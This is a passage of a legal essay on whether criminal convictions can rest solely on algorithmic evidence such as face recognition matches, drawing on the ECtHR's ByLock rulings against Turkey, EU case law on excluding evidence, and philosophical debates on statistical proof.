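Even if only one stranger in two million would score as high as Marsh, a search of 12 million licence photographs could return about six such strangers. A face match is therefore closer to the six-marker DNA profile that implicated Easton than to a modern DNA profile.

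A face recognition match is easier to retest because the still survives, unlike a driver's breath or the Traffistar's raw data. Marsh's lawyer can have another program or an examiner compare the still with his photograph, if she knows that police ran a search. But a second program would analyze the same few pixels and might well be misled by the same resemblance, whereas the retest that cleared Easton added new information by using four more markers.

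The German courts justified their relaxed standard of proof partly by the modest penalties for traffic offences. That reasoning doesn't extend to Marsh, who could go to prison if convicted of fraud.

On the factors in *Tsekiri*, a face match has one advantage over DNA. Nobody can carry Marsh's face to a bank counter by accident, as the paramedics apparently carried Anderson's DNA. If the still shows a man handing over the forged cheque, his conduct calls for an explanation, although he may not have known that the cheque was forged. It is less certain that he is Marsh. The prosecution in *Tsekiri* could give the jury a figure for how rarely a stranger's DNA would match, but no one can yet provide a comparable figure for a blurred still searched against a database of millions.

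## Is a conviction resting only on an algorithm's output invalid?

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, has not held that a conviction is invalid merely because it rests on a computer's output. It came closest in 2023, in the case of a teacher whom Turkish courts had convicted of terrorism mainly because a server's records showed that he had used a messaging app. The court had no basis for rejecting the finding that he used the app, but it held that using it didn't prove the crime and that he had no fair chance to test the data.

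### Four ways to attack a conviction

Suppose a court convicts Daniel Marsh of fraud on the face match alone. His lawyer could make four different claims:

| Claim | What a court does if it agrees | Principle that best supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The match is inadmissible | Ignores the match and decides on any other evidence | Adversarial trial |
| The match is insufficient | Acquits him | Presumption of innocence |
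| The conviction is unsafe | Quashes it on appeal, sometimes with a new trial | Adversarial trial and a reasoned judgment |
| The conviction is void | Treats it as if it had never existed | Judgment by a human court |

The presumption of innocence requires the prosecution to prove its case, but it doesn't set a minimum number of pieces of evidence, so a court can respect it and still convict on a single piece. But in the earlier example of software that always returns its top candidate, only 27% of matches were correct, so such a match on its own leaves far more than a reasonable doubt.

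In an adversarial trial, both sides can see the evidence and answer it. A reasoned judgment addresses the points that decide the case. If a judge wrote only that software had matched Marsh to the still, she wouldn't have answered his lawyer's objection that the search always returns somebody.

The right to a human court would matter most if software delivered the verdict. Marsh had a human judge or jury, even if they did little more than accept the software's match. His lawyer could cite the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores to argue that a judge who defers completely to software has let it decide the case, as a lender does when it draws strongly on a score. But that ruling concerned data protection, and no court appears to have applied it to a verdict.

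Courts rarely call a conviction void. In August 2026, the European Court of Human Rights (2026) held that the conviction of Osman Kavala, a Turkish businessman and human rights defender, was to be regarded as "null and void". Turkey had sentenced him to life in prison after convicting him of trying to overthrow the government. The court found a flagrant denial of justice and concluded that the authorities had wanted to silence him. A court that relied too heavily on a face match, but in good faith, would have done nothing comparable.

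Marsh would do better to argue that his conviction is unsafe. The Horizon appeals in *Hamilton* succeeded on this basis, but there the Post Office had also withheld evidence about its software.

### Absent witnesses and machines

Lawyers who think a machine's output can't be enough to convict someone may draw on a rule about absent witnesses. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives defendants the right to question the witnesses against them. The European Court of Human Rights used to treat a trial as unfair if the *sole or decisive* evidence for the conviction came from someone the defendant had never been able to question. Evidence is sole if it is the only evidence against the defendant, and decisive if it is likely to determine the outcome.

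The court relaxed this rule in *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011). An English jury had convicted Imad Al-Khawaja, a doctor, of indecently assaulting two patients. One of the patients died before the trial, so the jury heard her statement to police. Another jury convicted Tahery of a stabbing. The only witness who claimed to have seen Tahery do it was too frightened to testify, so the jury heard the witness's statement instead.

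The court now asked whether there was a good reason for the witness's absence, whether the statement was the sole or decisive evidence, and whether other factors made up for the lack of cross-examination. Al-Khawaja lost because the dead woman had told two friends about the assault soon afterwards, and the other patient described a similar assault. Tahery won because nothing comparable supported the statement against him, and the judge's warning to the jury wasn't enough.

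There is a good case for extending this approach to software, which Marsh's lawyer can't cross-examine either. But different factors, such as a chance to run the search again or see the rest of the candidate list, would have to make up for the lack of cross-examination.

In the Turkish case, the court cited *Al-Khawaja* only in passing, for the general idea that a trial must be fair overall. But it reasoned similarly that the more a conviction depends on one piece of evidence, the more it matters that the defendant can challenge it. The court also repeated an older principle that evidence needs less support if it is very strong and there is no risk that it is unreliable. This principle counts against any ban on sole reliance.

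### What the ByLock records showed

The facts come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). In early 2016, Turkey's intelligence agency accessed the main server of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, in Lithuania. The agency believed that only followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen used the app. That July, part of the army attempted a coup in which more than 250 people died. The government blamed Gülen's movement, which it had come to regard as a terrorist organisation.

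The agency's technical report counted 215,092 users on the server. The authorities linked around 100,000 of them to real people. One was Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher in Kayseri, who told police he had never heard of ByLock. In 2017, a court sentenced him to six years and three months in prison for belonging to an armed terrorist organisation.

The trial court relied on police reports based on the server's data. The appeal court also obtained telecoms companies' records of connections from Yalçınkaya's phone to the server, and asked an expert to check them. Connection records alone could mislead because phones could connect to the server without their owners' knowledge, as an earlier incident had shown. Turkey's Court of Cassation, its highest criminal court, considered this risk absent if the server also held a user ID for the person, as it did for Yalçınkaya. The Strasbourg court didn't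 have enough evidence to question the conclusion that he had used the app.

### A crime inferred from an app

The records showed only that Yalçınkaya had used ByLock. The Turkish courts inferred from this that he was a terrorist.

Article 7 of the Convention forbids punishment without law, including by extending an offence to people its definition excludes. Under Turkish law, a member of an armed terrorist organisation must have a continuous and active link with it, know that it commits or aims to commit crimes, and intend to further that purpose. The Turkish courts treated use of ByLock as proof of all these elements, regardless of what a person had written or to whom. The European Court of Human Rights said this created an "almost automatic presumption of guilt". Yalçınkaya could hardly defend himself, because showing that his messages were harmless would have made no difference.

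The court accepted that ByLock wasn't an ordinary app and that using it could suggest some connection with the movement. But the Court of Cassation itself had said that the movement had seven layers and that people in the outer two didn't necessarily know of any violent aims. ByLock had spread among ordinary followers, and anyone could download it from public sites for about two years.

The judges found a breach of Article 7 by 11 votes to 6. Euronews (2023) quoted Turkey's justice minister as protesting that the court had no business examining evidence that the Turkish courts considered sufficient. The objection is serious because the court usually leaves the weighing of evidence to national courts. The court answered that the finding about ByLock had replaced any finding about Yalçınkaya's knowledge and intentions. Better evidence that he had used the app wouldn't have supplied the missing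 finding. Michigan's benefits agency made a similar unsupported inference when its software treated a mismatch between two records as proof that a claimant had meant to cheat.

### Data the defence couldn't see

The court also found, by 16 votes to 1, that the trial had been unfair under Article 6. Yalçınkaya had asked for the raw server data and for independent experts to examine it. The Turkish courts neither granted these requests nor explained why not.

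The government later told the Strasbourg court that the data concerned more than 100,000 people and was unreadable without special software, and that disclosing it could compromise other investigations. The court accepted that these might be good reasons to withhold the data. A defendant has no right to everything in a huge collection of data. But no Turkish court had given Yalçınkaya these reasons, so he had never been able to dispute them.

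Judges have to examine evidence more closely when the defendant can't examine it himself, but the Turkish courts didn't do so. Nobody explained how the intelligence agency had kept the data intact during the months before prosecutors received it. Yalçınkaya had pointed out that the agency's lists of users were inconsistent, and the courts didn't respond. The appeal court asked police for his decrypted messages and contacts but ruled without waiting for them, and they arrived after his conviction had become final.

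He needed the data even though he had probably used the app. The prosecution relied on the same server to show that only members of the organisation used ByLock, and his own messages might have supported a different explanation.

Strictly speaking, his conviction rested on more than the records. Prosecutors also relied on his account at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a trade union and a teachers' association. All of this was legal at the time, and the Turkish courts never explained how it suggested terrorism. The Strasbourg court unanimously found that using the two memberships against him breached his freedom of association. A rule that merely required a second piece of evidence would therefore not have protected him.

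### After the judgment

The European Court of Human Rights' press summary *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023) reports that about 8,500 similar complaints were pending. The court told Turkey to correct the systemic problem, but it can't quash a conviction or order a retrial. It said reopening Yalçınkaya's case would be the most appropriate remedy if he requested it.

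He did, and in September 2024 a court in Kayseri convicted him again. It imposed the same sentence, according to *Legal community outraged as Turkish court ignores ECtHR ruling on teacher*, published by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group founded by exiled Turkish journalists.

The European Court of Human Rights then began deciding similar complaints in large groups. It found violations for 239 people in *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye* (2025) and for 2,420 more that December. It added 893 in June 2026, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey in 893 more cases over systemic flaws*. Three further judgments covered 947 people by late September, according to Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report.

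Which article the Strasbourg court relies on can greatly affect a retrial. Of the 2,420 people covered by its December 2025 rulings, it found a breach of Article 7 for 1,568 and of Article 6 for 852, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *From Evidence to Assumption* (2026). The post, by a former Turkish prosecutor, warns that national courts may repeat their legal errors where the Strasbourg court did not examine Article 7. After an Article 6 finding, a national court can hold a fair hearing and reach the same result on the same data, but after an Article 7 finding, it should have to prove what the person knew and intended before convicting again.

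In May 2026, the court extended its reasoning to a conviction that didn't depend on ByLock. *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent* (Yeşil, 2026) describes the case of Şaban Yasak, who had supervised students in the movement's educational network. The evidence included witness statements, his employment records, a bank deposit of 2,000 lira and his telephone contacts. The court again found that Turkish judges had assumed criminal intent instead of establishing it. Seven judges dissented on this point because they thought the majority was reassessing the evidence, which at most raised a question of fair trial. The ruling confirms that assuming intent can violate Article 7 even when the evidence, such as a bank statement, doesn't come from an algorithm.

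On 3 December 2026, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with the court's judgments, again called on Turkey to act. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026) gives the Turkish government's figures for the 2,659 people in the 2025 judgments. Courts had granted 1,499 of 1,598 requests for a retrial, and 24 of those cases had ended in final acquittals. The rest were still pending in October, so every reopened case that had finished had ended in an acquittal.

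### When must a court disregard evidence?

The European Court of Human Rights leaves the admissibility of evidence to national law. The EU's Court of Justice does too in principle, but it has made an exception that could apply to software.

In *Prokuratuur* (C-746/18), decided in March 2021, Estonian courts had convicted a person known as H.K. of theft and other offences. They relied partly on reports compiled from telephone data, which police had obtained with a prosecutor's permission. The Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation isn't independent enough to authorise such access. It added that a criminal court must disregard telephone data obtained in breach of EU law if three conditions are met:

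- the defendant can't comment on it effectively
- it belongs to a field that judges don't know
- it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact

This test goes back to *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), a European Court of Human Rights case about a young woman who died after repeated anaesthetics. A court-appointed expert interviewed hospital staff without telling her parents, who were suing the hospital. They could criticise his report afterwards, but by then it had effectively settled a medical question that the judges couldn't answer themselves.

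The EncroChat case (C-670/22) concerned encrypted telephones popular with drug dealers. French police secretly copied users' messages in 2020 and refused to reveal their method, which they treated as a defence secret. German prosecutors obtained the messages of users in Germany. In April 2024, the Court of Justice held that prosecutors could request this data without a judge's permission if German law allowed that in a comparable domestic case. It also held that a criminal court must disregard such evidence if the defendant can't comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence. The ruling didn't repeat the condition about fields unfamiliar to judges.

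Neither judgment forbids a conviction based only on a machine's output. If Marsh's lawyer receives the still, the candidate list, the threshold and the error rates, she can probably comment effectively, and the court may consider the match even if there is no other evidence. If the police refuse to say anything about the search, the court should exclude the match. Because nothing else connects Marsh to the cheque, it would then have to acquit him, as in any case where the excluded output was the only evidence.

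The Court of Justice hasn't said whether someone can comment effectively on a neural network's match if he has the network's error rates but not its code. It also hasn't applied this test to a face search, but the test may well apply because the Law Enforcement Directive governs how police handle face templates.

### Does breaking the rules on AI undo a conviction?

Article 26(10) of the AI Act and Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive restrict decisions based solely on software. Suppose that, after the AI Act's rule has begun to apply, police in an EU country break both by arresting Marsh on the match alone, and a court later convicts him.

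The breach probably doesn't invalidate the conviction by itself. The verdict is a separate decision from the arrest, made by people who have heard both sides. Neither provision covers what should happen to evidence after a breach. The match also existed before the unlawful arrest, so the breach didn't produce it. Marsh would have a better argument for excluding evidence that the arrest did produce, such as any statement he made in custody.

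The contrary argument relies on the principle of *effectiveness*, under which national procedure may not make rights under EU law impossible to use in practice. If police may not arrest a man on a match alone but a court may imprison him on it, he loses the protection when he needs it most. Police would also have little reason to obey the rule, especially in a country that doesn't fine its public authorities. According to its preamble, the directive also applies to the work of criminal courts, so judges can't dismiss its rules as a matter for the police.

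This argument has force, but *Prokuratuur* limits it. The Court of Justice relied on the same principle in that case, but required judges to exclude evidence after a breach only if the defendant couldn't respond effectively to that evidence.

Marsh's lawyer could make a simpler argument about sufficiency. If the output alone can't justify an arrest, which requires only suspicion, it seems strange that it could justify a conviction, which requires proof. A prosecutor could reply that police act quickly and hear one side, while a trial gives the defence time to test the match. That is a good answer if the defence did test it. But if nobody learned anything more about the search between the arrest and the verdict, the court is in no better position to judge the match than the detective was.

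### Free evaluation and corroboration

Judges in most of Europe decide freely how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Under this principle, called *free evaluation of evidence*, a German court can convict on one witness's testimony if it explains convincingly why it believes the witness. Marsh's match could in theory also be enough to convict.

English law does not generally require corroboration, but under *R v Turnbull* (1977) a judge must stop a case that depends on a poor-quality identification, such as a fleeting glance, unless other evidence supports it. The rule was made for eyewitnesses, but a judge could sensibly apply the same reasoning to a facial recognition search that used a blurred still.

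The Netherlands has firmer rules. A Dutch court may not convict solely on one witness's statement or on the defendant's confession. But the supporting evidence doesn't have to cover every part of the charge, and the code makes an exception for an officer's official report. If an officer saw a man break a window, the officer's report can be enough to convict him.

The Dutch code has no rule written for software. A printout showing a match would probably count as an ordinary document, which a court may use only in connection with other evidence. Prosecutors might try to avoid this by having an officer describe the match in an official report. That shouldn't work, because the officer saw only a name on a screen and did not witness the offence. An expert's report on the match would be harder to exclude, since the requirement for ordinary documents doesn't apply to it.

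In October 2020, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice acquitted a man who had been convicted of robbing a restaurant after witnesses picked out his photograph. They had described a robber about 1.70 metres tall, but he was 1.95. The court held that police must follow the identification steps in Brazil's Code of Criminal Procedure, which include showing the suspect with similar-looking people where possible. An identification from a photograph can start an investigation, but it can't support a conviction by itself, even if the witness repeats it in court.

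In June 2025, the same court made this approach binding precedent. Under that precedent, an invalid identification can't justify a conviction, or even detention before trial. A judge may still convict on independent evidence, meaning evidence that didn't result from the faulty identification. Even a valid identification must be consistent with the rest of the evidence.

These rules concern human witnesses, but they would suit face recognition better than the Dutch rules. A Dutch court could treat the match and the teller's choice from a line-up as two pieces of evidence. Under the Brazilian test, a court would ask whether the teller's choice depends on the match, as it does if police put Marsh in the line-up because of the match.

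A clear advantage of free evaluation is that judges can convict on a single piece of very strong evidence, whereas a strict rule would acquit guilty people who left no other trace. But free evaluation works only if judges know how strong the evidence is, and few can work out how much weight a similarity score deserves.

### Can a probability prove guilt?

Suppose judges did know the figures, and a match was 99% likely to be right. Philosophers disagree about whether a probability like this can ever be enough on its own to convict someone.

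In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random. No one saw him enter. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil claimant needs to show only that something is more likely than not. By that standard, the organisers should win. They could then sue every other spectator on the same evidence and win each time, even though 499 of the 1,000 had paid.

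Most people find it unacceptable to convict someone on statistics alone, and a higher probability of guilt doesn't seem to change that. If only ten of a thousand spectators had paid, a randomly chosen one would be 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, but few people would convict him on that basis. Many would convict him on the word of a guard who says he saw him climb the fence, even if guards are wrong more than 1% of the time.

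Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the difference lies in what caused the evidence. If the spectator climbed the fence, his climbing caused the guard to say so. His conduct has no such connection to the ticket count, which would be the same evidence against anybody in the crowd. Thomson thought a court needs *individualised* evidence, meaning evidence causally connected in the right way to what the defendant did.

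David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in 2012. Evidence is *sensitive* if it would probably have been different had the defendant been innocent. If the spectator had paid, the guard probably wouldn't have reported him, but there would still be about 990 gatecrashers in the crowd and the organisers would still accuse him. The three argued that sensitivity matters because it preserves people's reasons to obey the law, and didn't claim that it is valuable in itself. If a court would convict any spectator on the ticket count, buying a ticket doesn't protect anyone from punishment.

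DNA evidence is a difficulty for anyone who rejects convictions based on statistics. Suppose that ten million other people could have left the DNA on a car door, that the defendant's profile matches it, and that one unrelated person in a billion would match. If he was initially no more likely than anyone else to be the source, the odds are now:

1/10,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 100

That makes it about 99% likely that the DNA is his, the same figure as for the spectator. English courts may let a jury convict on such a match if the circumstances connect the DNA to the crime.

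Thomson could reply that whoever touched the door caused the trace, so the evidence is of the kind her account requires. But our only reason to believe that the defendant caused it is that his profile is rare, so her account depends on the sort of statistic it was supposed to replace. Sensitivity handles the case better, because if someone else had touched the door, the laboratory would almost certainly have found a different profile. Critics can object that this depends on what we imagine changing. If we suppose that the defendant is innocent but the profile on the door is the same, it still matches his.

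A face match can be sensitive and still probably be wrong. If someone else had cashed the cheque, a search of 12 million photographs would almost certainly have returned someone other than Marsh, so the match is sensitive. But when the software always returned its top candidate, 73% of the people it named were innocent. A court should want evidence that is sensitive and also makes guilt probable. The ticket count only makes guilt probable. A match from a search with a very low false positive rate could meet both requirements, as long as the culprit is in the database often enough. These theories would then give Marsh no reason to object merely because the evidence came from a machine.

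A risk score is different because software that rates Marsh as a likely fraudster based on his age, debts and neighbourhood would give him the same score whether or not he had cashed the cheque. A court shouldn't convict him on such a score alone, even if it is very accurate.

The ByLock records were sensitive to whether Yalçınkaya had used the app, since there would have been no case without his user ID and the connections from his phone. But they weren't sensitive to whether he was a terrorist, because the user ID and connection records would still have existed if he had used ByLock only to exchange greetings with other teachers.
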